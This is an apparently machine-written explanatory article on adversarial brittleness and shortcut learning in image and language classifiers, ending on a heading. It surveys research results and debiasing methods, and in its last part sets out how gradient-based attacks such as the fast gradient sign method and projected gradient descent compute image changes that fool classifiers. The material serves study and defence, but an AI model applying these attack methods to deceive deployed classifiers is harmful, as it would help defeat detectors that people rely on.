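# Adversarial brittleness: how crafted inputs exploit shortcuts in language and vision models

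## What crafted inputs and shortcuts are

Adversarial brittleness is the tendency of a machine-learning model to fail on inputs that someone has built or picked to make it fail. The model does well on ordinary inputs, and a person would have no trouble with the altered ones. An image classifier that labels most photographs correctly may name the wrong object after an invisible change to the pixels. A model that answers questions about encyclopedia paragraphs may give the wrong name once somebody adds an irrelevant sentence to the paragraph. Some researchers study these failures because people try to fool malware detectors and face-recognition systems. Others want to know what a model relies on when it gets an answer right.

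A model often relies on a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the surface pattern it uses no longer goes with the thing that pattern usually indicates. The surface pattern is called the cue, and it may be a texture, a word or a sentence form. A crafted input is an input that someone builds or selects so that the model errs while a person would still answer correctly.

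### From input to answer

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the standard test set CIFAR-10, has three brightness values per pixel, 3,072 in all. The classifier turns them into ten scores, one for each class it can name. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A worked example from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, has an image of only four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is

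$$0.2 \times 56 - 0.5 \times 231 + 0.1 \times 24 + 2.0 \times 2 + 1.1 = -96.8.$$

Other weights give a score of 437.9 for "dog" and something in between for "ship". The model picks the class with the highest score, which is "dog". Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest for as many training images as possible. A deep network stacks many such layers with a simple non-linear step between them, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

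A gradient lists how fast a score changes as each number it depends on changes. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the cat score with respect to the image is the list of cat weights. Brightening the fourth pixel by one step raises the cat score by 2.0, and brightening the second by one step lowers it by 0.5. In a deep network the rates differ from image to image, but software still computes them routinely because training depends on the same calculation. Training uses gradients to change the weights, but an attacker can keep the weights fixed and use gradients to change the image.

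A language model also turns an input into scores. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". It picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model can also classify text. To check whether a review is favourable, a user can add "The sentiment of this review is" after it and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Anything in the text that changes those two probabilities can change the classification, even if it has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion.

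An attacker can change the brightness values in an image by tiny amounts, but can change text only by swapping, deleting or adding tokens. A reader can see each of these changes to the text.

### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

The usual way to check a model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on the data set aside. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement.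 On pictures that broke the arrangement, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where stars appear and nothing usable about their shape.

At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the same answers on every picture that follows the training pattern, so they get the same score on any test set from the same source, however large it is. Telling the rules apart requires pictures in which shape, position and size point to different answers.

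Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested groups. Of all possible rules, only some fit the training data. Of these, only some also work on new data from the same source; the rest overfit. The rules that work on both include shortcuts, which fail when the data change systematically, and the intended solution, which keeps working. Standard benchmarks mostly test on data from the same source as the training data, so they can't distinguish shortcuts from the intended solution.

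Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what people wanted the model to do, so it can't be determined from the data alone. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define the terms formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. For a given task, some features of the input are relevant to the intended solution. A correlation between any other feature and the correct answer is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. Their running example is a classifier that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds and relies on whether there is water in the background. If the task were to name the bird's habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own appearance would be the spurious one.

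### The formal condition for an adversarial example

An adversarial example is a crafted input that someone makes by changing a normal input slightly, within a stated limit. Let $x$ be the original image, $c^*$ its correct class, $\delta$ the list of changes to its pixel values, and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to class $c$. In the formulation of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example when

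$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

The left-hand condition means that the class with the highest probability is wrong. The right-hand condition limits the size of the change, measured by a norm, to at most the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Several norms are used, including the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, this allows every value in the picture to change by up to eight steps at the same time, so a value of 56 could end up anywhere between 48 and 64.

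The condition above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack must produce a particular class $t$, so the left-hand side becomes $\arg\max_c p(c \mid x+\delta) = t$. Sometimes only one direction of error matters to the attacker. For example, someone hiding malware wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless.

The inequality assumes that people would judge the true class to be unchanged by so small a change, but this can be false. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered the class human labellers assigned, while the model's answer provably stayed the same and was therefore wrong. Real attackers, such as forgers and spammers, also have no reason to respect a limit on pixel values. Carlini,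 Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the definition because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails even under this tight limit will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. A model that succeeds under the limit may still fail against those attackers.

### What the attacker may do, and how to score the result

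A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what they know and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that nobody can refute a claim of robustness without one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computing effort among the attacker's capabilities.

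The most settled terms describe what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can usually only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or just the final answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls everything between these two gray-box, for instance when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. An attacker without access can also compute an adversarial example on a different model and try it on the target, and the example is said to transfer if it works.

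Carlini and colleagues recommend giving the attacker white-box access. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not necessarily the other way around.

Two measures recur in the results. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the wrong answer, or the attacker's chosen one. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under the strongest attacks tried. The two need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify 45 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if it counts only the 90 images the model originally got right, and 55% if it also counts the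 other ten.

Robust accuracy is also biased upward. In principle it counts the inputs for which no harmful change exists within the budget, but nobody can try every change, so researchers count the inputs for which their attacks found none. Better attacks may find more harmful changes, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true one. Even so, it can be far below ordinary accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 0%.

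Random testing is unlikely to reveal such a gap. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker searches for the failure instead of sampling at random.

### How the field began

The study of hostile inputs is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. Its modern form dates from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to build such inputs for neural networks. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

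*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared crafted changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. When the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got 51% right. Changes computed against the classifier, with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation, reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely separate images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took these findings as a sign that classifiers with excellent test results had not learned the concepts behind the labels.

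Crafted inputs for text followed in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which added distracting sentences to paragraphs and cut the average score of sixteen question-answering models from about 75 to 36 out of 100. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped a wide range of known failures under the name "shortcut learning", including image classifiers that relied on grass to recognise cows and a language model that judged arguments by the presence of the word "not". Steinmann and colleagues found that the same phenomenon is also called "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behaviour". The last is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them.

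### Small changes and misleading cues

This literature covers two kinds of brittleness that are easy to confuse. A model may be brittle to small changes, where an alteration that people can hardly notice changes its answer. It may also be brittle to misleading cues, where something that people can plainly see or read leads it to a wrong answer.

Szegedy and colleagues provide the standard example of a small change to an image. They started with a set of photographs that the network AlexNet had classified correctly. After they altered the photographs by less than 1% of the brightness range on average, AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich". Geirhos and colleagues discuss an example of a misleading cue, a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People can easily see the odd texture and still recognize a cat, but standard networks classify the picture as an elephant.

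Any edit to text is visible, so the closest equivalent of a tiny pixel change is a rewording that keeps the meaning. A model would be vulnerable to rewording if it answered "Prague" to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" but gave a different answer to "To which city did Tesla move in 1880?" Such tests are hard to produce in bulk because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Jia and Liang therefore used misleading cues. In one example, they took a paragraph reporting that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38 and added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model answered correctly before the addition but answered "Jeff Dean" after it.

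Jia and Liang described the contrast as one between oversensitive models, which treat two inputs with the same meaning as different, and overstable models, which treat two inputs with different meanings as the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made a similar distinction for images and found both faults in the same networks. These terms closely but not exactly match the distinction between small changes and misleading cues. The network that calls the cat an elephant, for example, is both too sensitive to texture and not sensitive enough to shape.

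A perturbation budget only makes sense for small changes. The elephant-skinned cat lies far outside a budget of 8/255, so high robust accuracy at that budget is weak evidence that a model will classify similar pictures correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether the two sorts of brittleness have the same cause. Geirhos and colleagues think the causes overlap. In their view, the tiny changes alter patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the class. Those patterns would then be cues like any other, and adversarial examples would be "at least partly" a result of shortcut learning. Salvatore and colleagues still describe the origin of adversarial examples as mysterious and favour a geometric account, in which the set of images that a network assigns to any one class is so vast that every image lies close to it. If they are right, even a network that had learned to recognise cats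 by their shape might misclassify a cat after a change too small to see.

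## How training produces shortcuts, and how they are found and removed

To train a classifier, the training software computes a loss for each example, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. The loss is near zero when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The software averages the loss over a batch of examples, computes the gradient of that average with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

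The loss is the same whether a correct answer came from a cue or from the feature people intended. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, giving green ground some weight in the "cow" score lowers the average loss, so training tends to do that. Photographs of cows on beaches work against this, but there are too few of them to change the result.

### When the cue is right more often than the real feature

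Suppose a model has to choose between two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and sees two features that take the same values. The cue $c$ matches the label in 95% of examples. The real feature $r$ matches it in only 90%, perhaps because the object is sometimes partly hidden. Given the label, the two features go wrong independently of each other. By Bayes' rule, the best possible prediction adds up their log-odds:

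$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,r)}{P(y=-1\mid c,r)} = c\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + r\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.94\,c + 2.20\,r.$$

Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the sum always has the same sign as the cue, so the model's answer follows the cue. The real feature affects only the probability the model gives that answer, which is 99.4% when the two features agree and 68% when they disagree.

In 1,000 ordinary examples, both features are right in 855, only the cue in 95, only the real feature in 45, and neither in 5. The combined rule gets 950 right, and a model that uses only the real feature gets 900. The average loss is 0.119 for the combined rule and 0.325 for the real feature alone, so minimising the loss leads away from the model that people wanted. The difference shows up once somebody interferes with the cue:

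| Test inputs | Model using both features | Model using only the real feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90% |
| Cue missing, so that it adds nothing to the sum | 90% | 90% |
| Cue set at random | 50% | 90% |
| Cue always reversed | 0% | 90% |

A stronger cue also makes the errors more confident. If the cue matched the label 99% of the time, the model would follow it with a probability of 92% when it conflicted with the other evidence. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found the same pattern in language models by planting a cue in the training text. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. With a probability they controlled, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise they drew it at random. As the surname became more predictive, the models recalled fewer facts correctly about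 people in the training text. They also replied "I don't know" less often to questions about strangers, although they had been trained to do so. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. Methods that flag likely errors from signs of uncertainty also got worse, and most were of little use when the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time.

### Simple cues come first

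The calculation above assumes that training finds the best combination of features. Real networks also learn some features sooner than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews several studies in which networks learned simple functions before more complex ones. The order matters because an example contributes less to the gradient once the model gets it right. With the logarithmic loss, its contribution is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct answer. This difference is 0.5 when the model is guessing between two labels and 0.05 once it gives the right one a probability of 95%. A network that learns a cue early therefore has little gradient left for learning the real feature.

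Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong this effect can be. They measured a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four. They built datasets in which every feature, simple or complex, predicted the label perfectly, and trained several kinds of network on them.

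To see which features a network used, they replaced the values of some features with values drawn at random from the dataset and left the others alone. Randomising the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all the complex features left accuracy unchanged, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. When the simple feature was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones, so they could learn them.

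The same thing happened with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph from CIFAR-10, and zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks learned to use the digit and ignored the photograph. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In one experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The trained networks reached about 95% on new data, but fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple feature. Networks can therefore learn a cue instead of a more reliable, real feature if the cue is easier to learn.

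Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simplified version of their data. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the effect explains failures on natural data. For that to be true, the misleading cues would have to be the simple ones. This is hard to check because nobody has a general way to count the pieces a decision boundary would need to recognize "grass" or "cow" in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this is why earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets.

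### Texture against shape

The best-known cue in natural photographs is texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the cat with elephant skin to test convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers took 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and clock. They used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then combined these with a style-transfer program, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 images, nearly all with the shape of one category and the texture of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories.

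People gave the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, a percentage known as the shape bias. The shape bias was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks.

A network can lower its training loss by relying on texture, because texture predicts ImageNet classes well. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified network that could only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline. The correct class was still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

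Repainting every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting stopped texture from predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on both sets and then again on the ordinary one reached 76.7%. The network's design had not changed, so the texture bias came largely from the training data.

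Many later models show a higher shape bias on these images. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report 87% for a very large vision transformer, a design that compares patches across the whole image. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used image generators as classifiers, choosing the label that best fit each picture, and found shape biases of 92% to 99%. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, fall between these models and the earlier ones. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured 53% to 74% when these models chose from a list of categories. Shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on how the question was worded, so asking a model to attend to shape helps only to a degree.

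Smaller models can also have a high shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that imitated what people see as they grow up, starting blurred, low in contrast and short of colour, and improving over a simulated 25 years. Shape bias rose from 34% to 90%. A milder version of the training reached 70% and raised ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. Limiting contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, while blurring alone produced only 41%. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still mostly followed texture, and adding guidance from language during training moved them towards shape.

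### What the texture test measures

Several researchers now doubt that the 2018 test properly measures reliance on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away surface detail but kept the edges, a ResNet-50 with basic training retained 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small-scale shape, it retained only 28%. On the same two tests, people retained 98% and 76%, and a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods retained 87% and 62%. The researchers conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts.

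The two results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. In the two-feature example, the model loses only five percentage points when the cue is missing, yet it follows the cue whenever the two features disagree. A network could likewise do well without texture and still follow texture when texture and shape indicate different classes. Weakening a feature shows how well a model performs without it, but an attacker is more interested in how the model behaves when the feature is misleading.

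The images are a more serious problem. Burgert and colleagues note that the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage over the shape. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), erasing the texture outside the object raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks as much as training on repainted pictures did.

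Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When networks could choose from their full list of classes, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The researchers made a new set, with separate pictures of clear shapes and clear textures, and scored how high each network ranked the correct class. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50 leaned towards texture on the old images, at 0.77, but scored 0.49 on the new ones. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on much larger collections of images, leaned towards shape.

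The 2018 figures therefore overstate how much ordinary networks depend on texture. They are still good evidence that a texture covering the whole picture can override a shape that people recognise, and someone crafting an input can add such a texture.

Vision-language models from 2025 also do worse when shown only an outline. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) asked models to name 1,160 Pokémon characters from colour pictures and from plain silhouettes. Accuracy fell from 79% to 49% for GPT-4.1, from 78% to 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 27%. *BareBones* attributes the drops to reliance on texture, but a silhouette also lacks colour and internal lines, so the drops can't be attributed to texture alone. On a set of thin objects, which have distinctive outlines, 16 open-weight models averaged 47.5% with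 the full picture and 46.5% with the silhouette.

### Finding a shortcut

The most direct way to detect a shortcut is to reverse the suspected cue, hold everything else fixed and see whether the answer changes. In the table above, the two models' scores differ by 90 percentage points when the cue is reversed, while the worse model scores higher on an ordinary test. Setting the cue at random, as Shah and colleagues did, also reveals a difference between the models, but removing the cue reveals none.

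The method works only if someone suspects the right cue and can change it without changing the correct answer. Replacing the background of a picture doesn't change the animal in it, but replacing a word in a sentence can change the meaning, and then a different answer from the model isn't evidence of a shortcut.

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) automate the search for shortcuts in small text classifiers. Their software estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's answer, for instance by masking the word and measuring how the output changes. A language model then weakens the most influential word or inserts a distracting one. Another model checks that the original and edited texts imply each other, and a separate filter rejects unnatural wording. The guided edits produced 2.3 times as many verified failures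 as unguided ones, and showed that the classifiers relied too much on names and formatting.

The weak point is the check that an edit preserves meaning. One of Chen and Besenk's example edits changes praise for a film's "fresh perspective" to "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A classifier that changes its label after that edit may be correct.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, go further by separating whether a pattern predicts the label in the training data from whether a particular model uses it. They applied their four-step program mainly to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In this dataset, the word "never" is associated with contradictions, though it does not make a sentence contradict another.

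1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so that the program can check the pattern on the whole dataset.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label more often than chance would explain. Each association has to appear again in a separate part of the data.
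3. The program looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually goes with. If the classifier still tends to give the usual label there, the pattern goes on to the next step.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly and consistently, the program counts the pattern as one that the classifier uses.

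The researchers tested two fairly small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on MNLI. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, including heavy word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second one. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. In one pattern, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern had one of the strongest links to contradiction in the data, with an odds ratio of 10, but neither model used it, so a search for correlations alone would have wrongly identified it as a shortcut.

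The researchers expected to find no shortcuts in film reviews, because words of praise express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. On two datasets of reviews, none of the 13 patterns they could test passed the last step. Rewriting a review to remove a given word while keeping the opinion left the classifier's answer almost unchanged.

The program can find only patterns that a short piece of code can express, which rules out cues such as topic or tone. The rewriting is also imperfect. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. When several patterns occur in the same text, the language model removes them together, so the measured effect of any one may be too large.

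### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy for a known cue is to make it useless for predicting the label. In the two-feature example, 1,000 training examples include, for each label, 475 with a matching cue and 25 with a reversed one. Keeping 25 from each of these four groups leaves a dataset in which the cue is right half the time. Its log-odds are then $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and the best prediction doesn't depend on it. Accuracy on ordinary data falls from 95% to 90%, because the cue is informative there.

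This throws away 900 of the 1,000 examples. Counting each rare example 19 times has the same effect on the average and keeps all the data, but a network may then memorise the 50 rare examples. Making new examples, where possible, avoids both problems, as when Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet.

Balancing by group requires knowing the cue in advance, knowing its value in every training example, and having some examples in every group. Ten cues that can each be present or absent, combined with two labels, make 2,048 groups, and many may be empty. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* argues that a model can still perform worse on one group when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

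### Weighting the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps all the data and changes what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(\theta; x, y)\;\big|\;g\,\big].$$

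Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups and $\ell$ for the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$. In practice, each group has a multiplier during training, which increases while that group's loss is high.

In the two-feature example, a positive weight on the cue raises the loss where the cue is reversed, and a negative weight raises the loss where the cue matches the label. The larger of the two losses is therefore smallest when the cue has zero weight. Both losses are then 0.325, the loss of the model that uses only the real feature.

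Group DRO needs to know which group each training example belongs to, and it does not protect against a cue that nobody used to define the groups. It can also fail in a network large enough to memorise its training data. Such a network can bring the training loss of every group, including the rare ones, close to zero and still follow the cue on new inputs. The maximum in the formula is then also close to zero, so training has almost no loss left to reduce.

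If nobody has recorded the groups, a first model's mistakes may reveal them. In the two-feature example, the model using both features gets only the 50 examples with a reversed cue wrong, so giving those examples more weight in a second round of training would counteract the cue. This works only if the first model makes enough mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their experiments on toxic online comments because BERT got only about 3% of the comments wrong.

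### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the real feature. Gavrikov and colleagues cite earlier work that found information about shape in the inner layers of networks that classified by texture. If the real feature is present, it may be enough to freeze all the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on a small balanced dataset, which changes how the network combines the features it has already learned. This takes much less compute than retraining the whole network, and only the examples in the small dataset need group labels.

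Ravuru and Srivastava tested their pattern-finding program on comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not. People had marked which of eight demographic groups each comment mentioned. After ordinary training, BERT's accuracy was 92.6% overall but only 59.0% in the worst of the 16 combinations of label and demographic group. They then retrained the last layer on data balanced according to the patterns that the program had found. Accuracy in the worst combination rose to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.0%. Earlier work that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1% in the worst combination. Without seeing those labels, the program had found patterns for six of the eight demographic groups, but it missed "male" and "female".

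Retraining the last layer did not help on the sentence pairs. BERT lost 3.4 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and became no more robust, and RoBERTa hardly changed. Ravuru and Srivastava think that a new last layer cannot correct for grammatical patterns spread across three labels. More fundamentally, the method can work only if the frozen layers already contain the real feature. In the network that Shah and colleagues analysed mathematically, training had barely changed the weights on the complex feature from their random starting values, so the frozen layers would have given a new last layer little information about that feature.

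Changing the whole network worked better on the sentence pairs. In a method called product of experts, a small model receives only the cues, and the main model is trained in combination with it. Because the small model already uses the cues, the combined predictions improve less if the main model uses them too. With extra weighting by group, the method raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a test set in which word overlap often suggests the wrong answer.

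On the comments, however, product of experts had a drawback. Ravuru and Srivastava compared a version that used their program's patterns with one that used a plain list of words associated with toxic comments. For all eight demographic groups, the version with their patterns was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned the group but less accurate on toxic ones.

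## How small image changes that fool a model are computed

An attacker can use a model's gradient to compute tiny pixel changes that fool it. This doesn't require working out which cue the model relies on, as exploiting a shortcut with a misleading cue does.

### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes with a single score, a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and the total is

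$$3{,}072 \times 0.02 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.93.$$

If the attacker tosses a coin for each value instead, most of the changes cancel out. The sum of many random pushes typically grows with the square root of their number, so the score moves by only about

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.02 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.035.$$

Both changes alter each pixel by the same amount, but the aligned change moves the score 55 times as far as the random one. If the score is the log-odds of the two classes and the model gave the correct class a probability of 80%, the aligned change can lower that probability to 37%, while the random change typically leaves it above 79%.

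This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the aligned change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single value changes by more than $\epsilon$. Whatever the size of the weights, the aligned change moves the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as random noise does, or 388 times as far for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

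A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. Making every pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, whichever pushed the classifier toward the wrong answer, raised the error rate to 99%. People could still read the digits.

### From one step to many

A deep network has no single list of weights linking pixels to the score, but its gradient at a given picture plays the same role for small changes. The fast gradient sign method uses it directly:

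$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $x$ the picture and $y$ its correct label. The attack uses one gradient calculation to change the picture in a way that raises the loss. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$. With the same $\epsilon$ as for the 3s and 7s, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

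The formula gives the worst possible change only if the model is linear. In a deep network the gradient changes during the step, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop raising it before the step ends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction the formula gives than in random ones.

Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

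$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}} J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of a step and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Take a pixel value of 56, a budget of eight brightness steps and an $\alpha$ of two. The permitted range is 48 to 64. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 64 after four rounds. A fifth round would take it to 66, and the projection returns it to 64. If the sign of the gradient later changes because other pixels have moved, the value comes down again.

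The loop often starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can repeat it from several starting points. In the version that *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes, the attacker keeps the change that produced the highest loss. For a targeted attack, the steps lower the loss for the attacker's chosen class instead.

Taking several small steps instead of one large one can make an attack much more effective. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255. One step made it misclassify 49.2% of the images, and ten smaller steps made it misclassify 99.6%. Repeated steps can still miss the most harmful change, because the search can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss, even though a more harmful change exists elsewhere within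 the budget.

### When the gradient is hidden or misleading

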